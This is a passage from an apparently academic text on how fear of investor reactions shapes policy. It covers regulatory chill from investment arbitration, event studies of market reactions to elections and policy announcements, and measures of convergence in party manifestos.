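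In 2013 New Zealand's government announced that it would go ahead with plain packaging but warned that tobacco companies might bring legal challenges, as they had in Australia. British American Tobacco's New Zealand company argued that the law would entitle it to compensation. The tribunal rejected the claim against Australia in December 2015, as *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* records, and New Zealand passed its law in September 2016. The law took effect in 2018.

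In Simon's terms, New Zealand's expected cost fell when Australia won, and the government then did what it had said it wanted to do. Fear of a claim probably explains much of the wait. However, *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions* (Milsom, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a review of 89 sources on non-communicable diseases (NCDs), reports that the government had been ambivalent about plain packaging. If so, Australia's case would also have given it a convenient reason to wait. The review also suggests that New Zealand acted partly to protect its reputation once Australia had gone first.

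In *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health policymaking?*, South African trade officials gave a similar account. They said their government held plain packaging back for about two years while it waited for rulings on Australia's law from the investment tribunal and the World Trade Organization, because it did not want to spend money on a regulation it might have to reverse. Jennifer Tobin's *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018) draws on legislative debates in Latin America and Australia, and finds that fear of arbitration delayed or weakened packaging laws in several countries.

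### What happened to disputed regulations

Governments can also abandon a rule after an investor challenges it. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, examined 809 claims filed between 1987 and 2017 and identified a specific disputed regulation in 371 of them. By 2018 the government had changed the regulation in the investor's favour in 88 of these cases (23.7 per cent) and had not done so in 167. They could not establish the outcome in the other 116, so the true share could be anywhere from 24 to 55 per cent.

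| Outcome of the claim | Cases | Regulation abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 39 | 34.5% |
| Settled | 28 | 10 | 35.7% |
| State won | 98 | 20 | 20.4% |
| Discontinued | 14 | 3 | 21.4% |
| Still pending | 111 | 14 | 12.6% |

These rows cover 364 of the 371 cases. The 20 regulations that governments abandoned after winning are the most surprising, because a tribunal had found that those governments owed the investor nothing. Moehlecke and colleagues argue that governments fear losing trade more than they fear the award. Many foreign companies belong to *global value chains*, in which firms in several countries each carry out part of the production of a good. If such a company cuts back, its local suppliers lose business too. They estimate that a claim substantially reduces this kind of trade, especially in the investor's own industry, so a legal dispute seems to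 activate structural power.

Their argument also adds to the earlier account of why clashes happen, because a government can retreat without having misjudged anything. Suppose a regulation is worth 10 to a government and has a one in five chance of provoking a reaction that would mean a loss of 30. The expected loss is 6, so the government adopts the regulation. If the reaction comes and repeal would avoid the loss, the government will repeal the regulation, even though its original estimate may have been right.

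The 23.7 per cent figure does not measure fear of arbitration, because Moehlecke and colleagues count a regulation as abandoned even if it expired or a domestic court struck it down. Expiry was the most common way for a regulation to end. One Argentine emergency law from 2002, which expired in 2018, led to 32 of the claims. If all 32 count as abandonments, leaving them out reduces the share to 56 of 339, or about 17 per cent. Governments also change many regulations that no foreign investor has disputed, and without knowing how often, a researcher cannot tell how much of the 17 per cent is due to the claims. Moehlecke and colleagues note an error in the other direction, since they leave out regulations that governments changed during negotiations before the investor filed a claim.

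### Vetting inside Canadian ministries

Officials may also learn from past claims to avoid further disputes. In the late 1990s the American company Ethyl claimed compensation from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) over a Canadian ban on imports of the company's petrol additive MMT. Canada settled for about 20 million Canadian dollars and repealed the ban. Several provinces had already defeated the ban in a domestic case, so Canada might have repealed it anyway.

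The legal scholars Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott think the claim's effect on Canadian officials was more lasting. They interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials in trade or environment ministries, and summarised the results in *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*. A former federal trade adviser told them that the Ethyl claim had "really spooked officials", who came to expect that Canada would lose any challenge. Environment ministries in Ontario, the main focus of the study, began to have lawyers check proposals against trade and investment agreements. One Ontario government lawyer reviewed up to four proposals a year. Officials in another large province described a team of about a dozen people who did hundreds of reviews a year.

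Ministers may know little about regulations dropped because of the risk of arbitration. A former minister in Ontario said he expected officials to settle concerns about arbitration before a proposal reached him. A former adviser to the province's cabinet said that the average minister would probably deny that trade law had any chilling effect, because no such decision had ever reached the minister. He thought an honest government lawyer who assessed these risks would say that it did.

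In the interviews described in the previous section, Fairfield learned about dropped tax reforms by asking finance ministers, which works when ministers make the decision. But if a lawyer stops a draft three levels below the minister, the minister can honestly say that nobody ever gave up a regulation for fear of a claim. The environment official who wrote the draft may know why it was stopped, but may also have learned what the lawyers will accept and stopped drafting anything else.

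Vetting does not stop every measure that risks a claim. Ontario banned the cosmetic use of pesticides in 2008 despite that risk, although most interviewees who mentioned the case doubted that the ban would have gone ahead without overwhelming public support. Interviewees disagreed about how much claims matter. Some called a settlement of 15 million Canadian dollars "pocket change", while a former environment official said it was a lot of money for his ministry.

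Another Canadian study found much less chill. Milsom and colleagues report that Côté (2014) surveyed 114 regulators in health, safety and the environment and carried out about 50 interviews. Few of the regulators knew much about the threat of investor claims or considered investment treaties when writing rules. Both studies could be right, because Côté concentrated on regulators, whereas Van Harten and Scott also spoke to lawyers, trade officials and political advisers. A regulator whose draft comes back with changes may take them for ordinary legal advice and never learn that a treaty was the reason. But the trade officials Van Harten and Scott spoke to may exaggerate the importance of treaties, because treaties are their job, and some may object to a rule because they believe in free trade rather than because they fear a claim.

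Van Harten and Scott did not count dropped proposals, and they say their findings may not apply elsewhere. According to Milsom and colleagues, governments in Peru, Guatemala, Panama, the Dominican Republic, Australia and New Zealand also vet new rules for similar reasons. But Berge and Berger cite a study of Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan in which officials seldom considered investment treaties, even though all three countries had faced several claims. This fits Berge and Berger's own finding that regulatory chill depends on a capable civil service.

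### Why vetting distorts a count of laws

Suppose ministries in two countries each want to pass 50 environmental rules a year. Country A does not check them against its treaties. It passes all 50, and investors file claims against two. Country B lost a dispute some years ago and now checks every rule. Its lawyers stop eight, it passes the other 42, and no investor files a claim. A researcher comparing the two countries finds that the one facing claims passes more rules. She might conclude that claims do not deter regulation, or even that they encourage it.

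She could avoid this by comparing B only with its own past, as Berge and Berger do. But if her data begin after vetting did, she will see 42 rules in a year with no pending claims and 42 in a year with three still pending from the earlier period. The number of claims will seem to make no difference, because officials are responding to the treaty rather than to the latest claim. Even if her data go back further, she has to work out how much of the drop from 50 to 42 came from vetting and how much from other changes in B's politics over the same years.

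The count also gives every rule equal weight. If B's lawyers weaken eight rules instead of stopping them, the country still passes 50. A law that requires a mining company to produce a report counts for as much as one that closes the mine. The count can even rise while regulation gets weaker, as when a government replaces a strict regulation with two weak ones.

A claim against one country can affect others. New Zealand waited because of a claim against Australia, but a comparison based on claims against New Zealand would treat the years it waited as unaffected by any threat.

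These errors all tend to hide chill, but counting laws can also exaggerate it. In an economic crisis, a government may break its promises to investors, which brings claims, and also postpone environmental rules it can no longer afford. Claims would then coincide with fewer rules even if nobody feared arbitration. Berge and Berger's result for the seven most capable states could partly reflect such pressures. The absence of an overall effect is therefore weak evidence that treaties do no harm, and the effect in capable states needs supporting evidence from inside their ministries. Interviews in Canada, one of the seven, provide some.

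### The case for the treaties

States won both tobacco cases. The tribunal in the Australian case dismissed the claim on jurisdiction, without deciding whether plain packaging broke the treaty. The tribunal in the Uruguayan case ruled on the substance and found that the rules had not violated the company's rights (*Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay*, a note in the Harvard Law Review). According to *Tobacco Control Measures and International Investment Law After Philip Morris v. Australia*, the two rulings confirmed or expanded states' power to regulate and made arbitration harder to abuse. Garcia Sanchez (2023), in *Defrosting Regulatory Chill*, argues from 25 years of disputes that the treaties have chilled energy policy less than most people believe.

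These rulings should make governments less afraid of similar claims, but they took years to arrive. The Australian case lasted four years and the Uruguayan one six, and Uruguay needed money from Bloomberg Philanthropies to defend itself. A company can therefore profit from a claim it expects to lose. If a packaging law in another country would cost the company 50 million dollars a year, and its claim leads that country to wait two years, the company avoids 100 million dollars in losses by bringing a case that might cost it 10 million. But it also risks a ruling that governments can cite against it for years.

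Berge and Berger offer a different defence, suggesting that some chill may be "sound risk management" by states that do not know what a rule will cost them. A ministry that waits a year for a tribunal's decision before passing a similar rule may save its taxpayers a large award. Governments also signed the treaties to limit what they could do to foreign investors. If a minister drops a plan to seize a foreign factory without compensation because of a treaty, the treaty has done what its signatories intended. Tienhaara's often-cited definition of chill accordingly covers only good-faith regulation, so a researcher has to decide which dropped rules were proposed in good faith before counting them.

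Economists make a broader version of this argument. A government has little reason to care about the losses of foreign shareholders, since they do not vote there. Suppose a regulation would benefit its citizens by 60 and cost a foreign company 100. Without a treaty, the government would adopt it, leaving the world 40 worse off. If it had to compensate the company in full, it would pay 100 to gain 60, so it would drop the rule. It would still adopt the rule if the benefit were 150. Eckhard Janeba's *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* (2016) models this problem with vague laws and tribunals that can make mistakes, and finds no under-regulation from the standpoint of world welfare.

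The argument depends on counting a dollar of a tobacco company's profit as equal to a dollar's worth of a poor country's health, which many people would reject. It is also weaker when claims are expensive to defend against. If fighting the claim over the second regulation cost another 60, the government would pay 160 for a gain of 150 and would drop a rule that would have left the world better off. The argument is only that stopping a regulation is not always bad, which is consistent with treaties stopping some of them.

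### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the vetting records. A province that reviews proposals hundreds of times a year may have a list of what its lawyers examined, what risk they saw, and what happened next. Suppose the list contained 300 proposals, and the lawyers had marked 40 as likely to provoke a claim. If ministries had dropped 52 of the other 260, or 20 per cent, the researcher would expect them to drop about eight of the 40 for ordinary reasons. If they had dropped 20 of the 40, about 12 would remain to be explained.

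Some of the 12 might be missing for reasons unrelated to arbitration. Rules that upset foreign investors often also upset domestic firms, which lobby against them. The researcher would therefore want to know what happened to similar proposals once investors could no longer bring claims. Several governments have ended or limited arbitration, which makes the comparison possible in principle. Horn (2023) helps explain why they chose such different reforms. In his model of treaties and climate policy, wider exemptions and lower compensation can address the problem of stranded investments, but one of the two countries may refuse them. Abolishing arbitration is a less effective remedy for regulatory chill but is easier for both countries to accept.

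The European Union decided in 2024 to leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which has produced 41 per cent of all claims over fossil fuels. Investments made before a member leaves stay protected for twenty years, but later ones get no protection. If the treaty was deterring governments, they should become willing to restrict new oil and gas projects sooner than old ones. They might do so anyway, because stopping an unbuilt project is cheaper and puts fewer people out of work.

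Canada provides a cleaner test. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended American investors' right to bring claims against Canada, apart from a three-year period for older investments that closed in 2023. Investors from some other countries can still claim under their own treaties. If fear of arbitration was holding rules back, government lawyers should since have let through more rules that mainly affect American companies, but no more that mainly affect companies from those other countries. However, the tariff threat that ended the digital services tax in 2025 gave Canadian officials a new reason to avoid offending American companies, so only the records from 2023 and 2024 are likely to be of much use.

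## What market reactions to elections and announcements reveal

Investment treaties protect only some investors, and only against some kinds of loss. Most of the punishment that Lindblom and Block described would come from people selling shares, currency or government bonds, and treaties don't show how much that would harm a government. But market prices give a running estimate of what investors expect to lose. When voters elect a party that shareholders dislike, share prices usually move before the party has done anything, and researchers can measure the move in what economists call an *event study*. The result is evidence about *c*, the harm a government fears from a reaction, although a loss to shareholders is not always a loss to the government.

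### From a price change to an abnormal return

Suppose a left-wing party wins a general election on a Sunday. A researcher first chooses an *event window*, the period over which she measures the price change. She picks Friday's close to Monday's close, when the country's share index falls from 1,000 to 975, or 2.5 per cent.

She then estimates the *expected return*, which is what shares would have done without the election. Over the previous year, the index typically moved by 1.25 per cent when world share prices moved by 1 per cent. World prices rose by 0.4 per cent that Monday, so she would have expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. The *abnormal return* is the difference:

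abnormal return = actual return − expected return = −2.5 − 0.5 = −3 per cent

Finally, she compares this with ordinary days. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent a day, a fall of 3 per cent is unlikely to be chance. Over 40 trading days, or about two months, the standard deviation grows to roughly √40 × 1 = 6.3 per cent, and a fall of 3 per cent would not be unusual. A longer window gives investors time to learn who the finance minister will be, but it also includes more unrelated news.

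### Correcting for what investors expected

If the polls had favoured the left, investors would have sold some of their shares before the vote, and Monday's fall would capture only what surprised them. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, give the correction:

full effect = price change / (1 − prior probability)

If investors thought the left had a 70 per cent chance of winning, a 3 per cent fall when it wins implies a full effect of 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 per cent. Suppose the index would stand at 100 if the left were certain to lose and at 90 if it were certain to win. With a 70 per cent chance of a left victory, the index stands at 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93 before the vote. The victory takes it from 93 to 90, a fall of 3 points, because the index had already lost the other 7 during the campaign.

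The result depends heavily on the prior probability. The same 3 per cent fall implies an effect of 6 per cent if the researcher assumes an even race, and 30 per cent if she assumes investors were already 90 per cent sure of the outcome. Snowberg and colleagues take the probability from a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 70 per cent.

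The American presidential election of 2004 illustrates the method. On the afternoon of the vote, leaked exit polls showed John Kerry ahead in many contested states. George W. Bush's chance of winning fell by about 30 points on the prediction market, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.7 per cent. Dividing the price change by the change in probability implies that a Kerry victory instead of a Bush victory would lower share prices by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 per cent. That night, as the votes came in, Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the futures by 1.3 per cent, which implies a difference of 2 per cent. Averaging over every half hour gave 2.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5.

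Snowberg and colleagues then worked out what a researcher without a prediction market might have found. They combined nine reasonable event windows with prior probabilities of 30, 50 and 90 per cent. The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5 to 12.8 per cent, and only one equalled 2.1 per cent. A researcher could have concluded in good faith that investors preferred Kerry.

Even a study of many elections needs a good measure of how likely investors thought each result was. Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov in effect assumed even odds for every presidential election from 1928 to 1996, and found no reliable difference between the stock market's reactions to Republican and Democratic victories. With even odds, the estimated gain from a Republican victory is 1.3 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9. When Snowberg and colleagues used odds from historical betting markets instead, the estimate rose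 to 3 per cent, with a standard error of 1.2. Errors in the assumed odds weaken the measured relationship between election surprises and prices, which pushes the estimate towards zero.

Unrelated news can also fall inside the window. In 2006 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, resigned the next day. A researcher might have concluded that the Republicans' loss of the House of Representatives lowered share prices by over 2 per cent if the window closed before his resignation, or raised them by more than 2 per cent if it closed afterwards. Snowberg and colleagues matched futures prices to the changing odds through the night, and found that the change of control had no effect in the House and lowered share prices by 0.2 per cent in the Senate.

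### Narrow victories

Few countries have had prediction markets for long, so this correction is unavailable for most elections. *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets* (Girardi 2020) avoids the need for it by comparing elections that the left narrowly won with elections it narrowly lost. This *regression discontinuity* design looks for a jump in the outcome at the threshold between defeat and victory.

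If the index is worth 90 under the left and 100 otherwise, and investors consider the race even, it stands at 95 before the vote. It then falls by 5 if the left wins and rises by 5 if the left loses. The gap between the two changes is 10, which is the full effect. If investors put the left's chance at 60 per cent, the index stands at 94 and either falls by 4 or rises by 6, so the gap is still 10. The researcher does not need to know the prior probability, as long as it was the same on average before narrow victories as before narrow defeats.

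In the *Online Appendix for Partisan shocks and financial markets*, Girardi works out what happens if investors can partly foresee close election results. Suppose the index would be 10 lower after a left victory than after a defeat, and investors gave the left a 70 per cent chance before its narrow victories but only 40 per cent before its narrow defeats. The index would then fall by 3 after a victory and rise by 4 after a defeat, a gap of 7 instead of 10. Comparing the two reactions therefore understates the effect, and would find none if investors could foresee close results perfectly.

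Girardi studied 758 national elections held between 1945 and 2018. Over the two months around the vote, share prices did 12 to 15 percentage points worse after narrow left victories than after narrow left defeats. This gap includes any rise after conservative victories, so shares did not necessarily fall by that much when the left won. The effect was about twice as large when the left party's platform was more interventionist than the median, and about four times as large in developing countries as in rich ones.

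For parliamentary elections, Girardi had to allow for coalitions, because a left majority does not always produce a left government. Winning more than half the seats raised the chance of a left-led government by only about 30 percentage points, so the estimate scales up the change in share prices accordingly. This makes the estimated effect for parliamentary elections (about 18 points) less certain than the one for presidential elections (about 10 points), where the winner takes office.

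An earlier draft, *Partisan shocks and financial markets* (Girardi, 2018), used 929 elections and gives more detail on timing. Shares lost 5 to 7 points on the first trading day, a drop that is hard to attribute to anything but the election result. The currency lost about 10 points against the dollar over three months. After six to twelve months, outcomes varied so widely that the data were consistent with large gains or large losses.

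The draft also cites an earlier event study of elections in rich democracies, which did not adjust for expectations and found an average fall of only 1.7 points after left victories. If expectations alone explained the difference between 1.7 and 13, investors would have had to be, on average, about 87 per cent sure of a left victory beforehand, which seems too high. Some of the difference is probably because Girardi included developing countries and used a longer window.

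Government bond yields, the interest rates at which governments can borrow, barely moved in any of Girardi's samples. This matters for anticipated reactions because bond yields affect the government directly. A state with debts of 60 per cent of GDP that had to refinance all of them at an extra half a percentage point would pay 0.3 per cent of GDP more each year. A fall in share prices costs shareholders first. It may only mean that investors expect more of the same national income to go to wages and taxes, which a left-wing government might regard as success. If the fall discourages firms from investing, tax revenue and employment will suffer, but an event study does not measure that. A fall in the currency affects ministers more directly because it makes imports more expensive.

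Ornstein, Hays and Franzese (2022), in *The interest premium for left government*, compared parliamentary elections in which a left party or alliance narrowly became the largest with elections in which it narrowly fell short. In countries with few parties, bond yields were about half a percentage point higher a month after the left came first, though the range of uncertainty just reached zero. In countries with many parties, where coming first is a weak predictor of who will govern, yields did not react. The effect was larger when the two main parties were far apart ideologically, and it was clearest from the 1950s to the 1970s.

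This timing is surprising if investors discipline governments mainly by moving their money abroad, since capital moved less freely then than later. Ornstein and colleagues suggest that investors had more reason to care who won in those decades because governments had more freedom over spending and interest rates. Later governments may have had so little room to act that investors stopped caring. But the samples are small, with only 38 elections in countries with few parties between 1945 and 1975, and independent central banks or growing agreement between parties could also explain the change. In Girardi's results, by contrast, shares reacted about as strongly after 1990 as before, and in the 2018 draft the currency's reaction was stronger. Shareholders evidently still expected left-wing governments to do things they would dislike.

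### What a calm market can mean

Investors also consider whether the government will be able to carry out its programme. The full effect of an election is therefore roughly

full effect = chance that the policy is enacted × cost to investors if it is

Suppose a party promises a tax that would reduce share values by 10 per cent. If investors think the tax would have an 80 per cent chance of becoming law after the party wins, the victory lowers prices by 8 per cent. If they think the chance is only 10 per cent, prices fall by 1 per cent, although the tax would cost them just as much. The table also includes a mild tax, and shows the fall a researcher would see on the day of the victory if investors had already put the party's chance of winning at 70 per cent.

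| Party's position | Cost if enacted | Chance of enactment | Full effect | Fall on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to pass a harsh tax | 10% | 0.8 | 8% | 2.4% |
| Unlikely to pass a harsh tax | 10% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Free to pass a mild tax | 1.25% | 0.8 | 1% | 0.3% |

The cases in the last two rows would look the same in the data. A fall of 0.3 per cent is also too small to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement, so a researcher would probably report that the election had no effect.

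*Do markets punish left governments?* (Sattler 2013) provides the best evidence that the chance of enactment matters. It examines share prices after 205 elections since the 1950s. Where the incoming government faced few political constraints, shares dropped considerably after a left victory and rose after a right one. These effects lasted, and grew as investors learned who would be in the government. Where political constraints were strong, the effects disappeared. *The Price of Populism* (Stöckl and Rode 2020) reports something similar for Western democracies, where the success of far-left populists caused less financial insecurity than their rhetoric might suggest.

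Sattler's constraints are those that limit a government's discretion, such as a second chamber that can block its bills. His finding does not show that fear of investors has the same effect, but the same reasoning would apply. Suppose ministers want the harsh tax but will drop it at the first sign of capital flight, and investors know this. Investors might then put the chance of enactment at 10 per cent, and prices would hardly move on election night because investors' strong influence over the government had already made the tax unlikely.

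A party may also adjust before the election. *Chile's markets fell after people elected a leftist president. That's not unusual*, an article republished by Almendron, reports that Brazilian markets fell in 2002 when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva looked likely to become president. He moved to a more investor-friendly programme before the vote. An event study of election day would have measured investors' reaction to the revised programme. Studying the campaign instead would require separating the effects of Lula's rising chances and his changing promises, which pushed prices in opposite directions. Girardi acknowledges this limit in the 2018 draft, which does not try to establish whether parties write their platforms with investors in mind.

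Investors may have good reason to expect fiscal restraint from left-wing governments. The Loop's *Left-wing austerity during international crises* reports that left-wing governments in advanced democracies pursued tighter budgets than right-wing ones in the crises of the early 1990s and after 2008, and attributes this to pressure from financial markets. If investors expected this, they had little reason to sell bonds when the left won.

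Market reactions can still be informative when a researcher knows what the parties promised. *Elections, Macroeconomic Preferences and Financial Market Constraints* (Sattler 2009) proposes that if parties' manifestos differ widely but share prices do not react to an unexpected election result, investors do not expect the promised policies to be carried out. This method identifies promises that investors disbelieve, but it does not detect policies that a party was too afraid to promise.

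### Announced, leaked and reversed policies

An announcement concerns fewer policies than an election, so its effect on prices should be easier to attribute to a particular measure. But Snowberg and colleagues note that policy changes rarely appear suddenly, because governments develop them over months or years. By the time a minister announces a tax, investors may have heard about it from a consultation paper, a newspaper or her party's last conference.

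Carnahan and Saiegh (2021), in *Political shocks and asset prices*, show how much the effect of political events on share prices depends on surprise. They examined 125 events in Argentina between 1967 and 2020, including 62 changes of economy minister or central bank governor, and used newspapers to establish when each became public. The size of share price fluctuations, in either direction, roughly doubled after coups, presidential resignations and the death of a president in office. It rose by 15 to 62 per cent after elections, a lost war and changes in who ran the economy, and did not change when a new president took office on a date known well in advance.

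An event study measures price changes around a date, so it cannot include a proposal that ministers drop in private. The announcements it does include are a selected sample. Suppose a government considers ten taxes that would reduce share values by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 per cent, but is afraid to announce any that would reduce them by more than 6 per cent. If each announcement is a complete surprise and investors are sure the tax will pass, a researcher will find an average fall of 3.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for all ten taxes. If the government then becomes more fearful and announces only the two mildest, the average fall shrinks to 1.5 per cent, and the researcher might mistake the government's greater fear for greater tolerance among investors.

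Leaks reveal some of the missing taxes but create a different bias. An official may leak a tax he opposes because he expects a bad reaction, and a minister may leak one she expects to be popular. Investors may also doubt that a leaked tax will become law. If they put the chance at 10 per cent, news of a tax that would cost them 8 per cent lowers prices by 0.8 per cent, less than an ordinary day's movement in the earlier example.

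Reversed policies are easier to study because prices change once when the policy is announced and again when it is reversed. In September 2022 the British Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about 45 billion pounds of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. Yields on thirty-year government bonds rose from under 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within three trading days. His successor cancelled most of the cuts on 17 October, and yields fell that day. This suggests that investors were reacting to the cuts themselves, and that they can punish a right-wing government too.

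Even so, the size of the reaction is hard to interpret. Pension funds that had to raise cash quickly sold government bonds, which pushed yields higher than investors' opinion of the policy alone would have. The Bank of England then bought bonds to stop the rise. As with other clashes, governments that misjudge a reaction may also be atypical.

### Prices by the minute

Prediction markets have grown much larger since 2004, and researchers can now follow an election's odds almost continuously. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Political Capital*, combined five-minute prices from the prediction market Polymarket with the share prices of 71 American companies during the 2024 presidential campaign. They classified each company as Republican or Democratic by its political donations. When Donald Trump's chance of winning rose by one percentage point, a gap of 0.25 per cent opened between the two groups'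 returns. The gap appeared within the first hour and lasted about 60 trading days.

These data largely solve the problem of choosing a window, because the researcher can see when the odds moved and doesn't have to guess the prior probability. They also allow a check against an event that no company or economic report caused. After a gunman shot at Trump on Saturday 13 July 2024, his odds rose 7.5 points by Monday morning, and Republican companies did 1.2 per cent better than Democratic ones that day. That is about 0.16 per cent per point, somewhat less than the main estimate. If the main estimate held from certain defeat to certain victory, it would imply a gap of 25 per cent, which seems large for companies that differ mainly in their donations, so the effect of small changes in the odds may not scale up proportionally.

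Comparing two groups of companies also removes whatever affects both equally. This is useful when a recession scare both lowers all share prices and hurts the governing party's chances. But if a candidate promised to raise taxes on every company's profits, and both groups lost 5 per cent, the comparison would show no effect. It would also miss a general loss of business confidence, the reaction Block describes.

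Amburgey (2025), in *How Election Shocks Impact Markets*, used daily betting odds from the seven American presidential elections between 2000 and 2024, and removed changes in the odds that economic and financial news could explain. News that helped Republicans raised the share prices of traditional energy and defence companies and lowered those of clean energy companies. When Amburgey considered only election results, the effects on energy and defence did not last. Much of the adjustment had taken place before election day, as investors responded to debates and scandals.

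The odds can be wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, and found that prices of political contracts are persistently too close to 50 per cent. If a contract costs 70 cents when the true chance is 80 per cent, a 3 per cent fall in share prices implies an effect of 10 per cent after the correction, instead of 15. The error would matter less if shareholders made the same mistake, because the formula depends on the odds they believed, not the true odds. Researchers cannot directly check whether shareholders and election bettors hold the same beliefs.

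Prediction markets can also be slow. *Reading the Count* (2026) reconstructed which results from 499,205 polling sections were public at each moment on the night of Brazil's 2026 presidential runoff. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied about four times as much uncertainty as a projection published live. A researcher who relied on those prices would think investors were still in doubt after the result had become fairly clear. Brazil also votes on a Sunday, when its stock exchange is closed, so there are no share prices to compare with the minute-by-minute odds until Monday morning.

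Prediction markets could help more if they covered policies as well as elections. Suppose the left wins an election, and a contract that pays $1 if a wealth tax becomes law then trades at 10 cents. Suppose also that the abnormal return, corrected for the odds of the victory, is −1 per cent. If investors are worried only about the wealth tax, its cost to them is 1 / 0.1 = 10 per cent, and the researcher can rule out a harmless tax as the reason for the small market reaction. She would still not know whether the tax is unlikely because ministers fear investors, because parliament would reject it, or because ministers never wanted it.

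## Whether party manifestos have converged

If a party is too afraid to make a promise, an event study cannot show how investors would have reacted to it, but the party's manifesto may show that the promise is missing. Parties in most established democracies publish a manifesto before each national election, and researchers have coded manifestos going back to the 1940s. If all the parties that expect to govern fear the same reactions, they should give up the same promises, and their manifestos should become more alike before the election.

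A party could instead make the promise, win, and retreat later. Ward, Ezrow and Dorussen (2011), in *Globalization, Party Positions, and the Median Voter*, explain why it might drop the promise before the election. Voters who like a left-wing programme may still expect investors to force the government to abandon it, and may vote for the right to avoid the crisis. The party therefore has to consider how voters expect investors to react.

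Ward and colleagues model two parties that care about policy as well as winning and do not know exactly where the median voter (the one with half the electorate on either side) will stand. Suppose both parties expect the median voter to be at about 5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). With a moderate amount of uncertainty, the left party chooses 3 and the right party chooses 7. The economy then opens up, and voters stop believing in any programme to the left of 4. The left party would be sure to lose at 3, so it moves to 4. A left victory would now be less bad for the right party, so the right party moves slightly further right, to about 7.1. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.1.

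If the parties expected the median voter to be at 6.5, they would choose 4.5 and 8.5 even in a closed economy, and a limit at 4 would not affect either choice. Investors would get a business-friendly left party without having influenced it, which Barry would call luck.

### Turning a manifesto into a number

Most studies of convergence use the Manifesto Project, an academic archive of coded election programmes. A trained coder divides each manifesto into *quasi-sentences*, which make one statement each, and assigns every one to one of 56 categories, such as nationalisation or law and order. "We will build hospitals and nationalise the railways" counts as two. The project's usual left–right score adds up the percentages in 13 categories that it associates with the right and subtracts the percentages in 13 that it associates with the left:

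score = right-wing percentage − left-wing percentage

The score can range from −100 to +100. A manifesto with 1,000 quasi-sentences, 300 of them left-wing and 100 right-wing, scores 10 − 30 = −20, about what the Spanish Socialists scored in 2000. Adding 100 and dividing by 20 converts this to 4 on the 0 to 10 scale.

To measure how far apart a country's parties are, researchers often use an index that the political scientist Russell Dalton proposed in 2008:

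polarization = √ Σ *v* × ((*p* − average) / 5)²

Here *v* is a party's percentage of the vote, *p* is its position from 0 to 10, and the average weights each position by votes. If two parties each win half the vote and stand at 3 and 7, both are 2 away from the average of 5, and the index is √(50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.16) = √16 = 4. If they move to 4 and 6, the index falls to √(50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.04) = √4 = 2.

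The index can also hide convergence. Suppose that after the two parties move to 4 and 6, a new party at 10 wins 20 per cent of the vote and leaves them with 40 per cent each. The index is then about 4.4, higher than at the start, although the parties that might form a government are half as far apart. A researcher studying anticipated reactions should therefore measure likely governing parties separately from the rest.

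### Policies that moved to Brussels

Nanou and Dorussen (2013), in *European integration and electoral democracy*, studied manifestos for elections between 1968 and 2005 in Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union (EU) before its 2004 enlargement. They measured how far apart the parties stood in nine policy domains and compared this with experts' ratings of how much the EU decided in each domain at the time. Monetary policy, for example, was purely national in 1951 and almost entirely European by 2000, while national governments kept most of their control over defence.

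Researchers found that parties' positions tended to draw closer in policy areas where the EU's role had grown. EU law overrides national law and is hard to renegotiate, so a party that promises to defy it risks losing credibility with voters.

Parties might have grown alike for other reasons, such as the shrinking of the industrial working class, so convergence alone would be weak evidence of the EU's influence. Comparing policy domains helps to separate out such causes, as in a difference-in-differences estimate. If the gap between a member state's parties fell from 4 to 2 on monetary policy but only from 4 to 3 on defence, the EU's growing role could account for a fall of 1. If the gap in Norway, which is outside the EU, had also fallen from 4 to 2 on monetary policy, the EU would be an unlikely cause. Nanou and Dorussen found no such narrowing outside the EU. They could also compare nine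 of the member states with themselves before they joined.

The comparison is still open to objections. Governments may hand a policy area to the EU because their main parties already agree about it. Countries that join may also differ from those that stay out. And EU rules are written down, so a party can look up what it may not do, whereas fear of investors sets a much vaguer limit, which parties may place at different points.

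Larger, mainstream and pro-EU parties moved most, according to Nanou and Dorussen. This fits the theory, because a party that expects to govern will have to answer for its promises, while a small protest party can promise whatever it likes. But their earlier study of manifestos from 1951 to 2001, *European Integration, Intergovernmental Bargaining, and Convergence of Party Programmes* (2006), found an especially strong effect on Eurosceptic parties in member states. Dorussen and Nanou also suggested a different motive there. A government can get a better deal in Brussels if it can say that its parliament would reject anything less, so rival parties may unite to strengthen its bargaining position in pursuit of something they all want. Labour and the Conservatives both defended Britain's budget rebate in 2005, and Greek parties of all kinds defended subsidies for olives, cotton and tobacco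 in 2004.

### Voters and world markets

Ward and colleagues tested their model on manifestos from 15 Western European countries between 1973 and 2002. They took voters' positions from surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), and measured economic globalization with an index that combines trade, investment and the rules restricting them.

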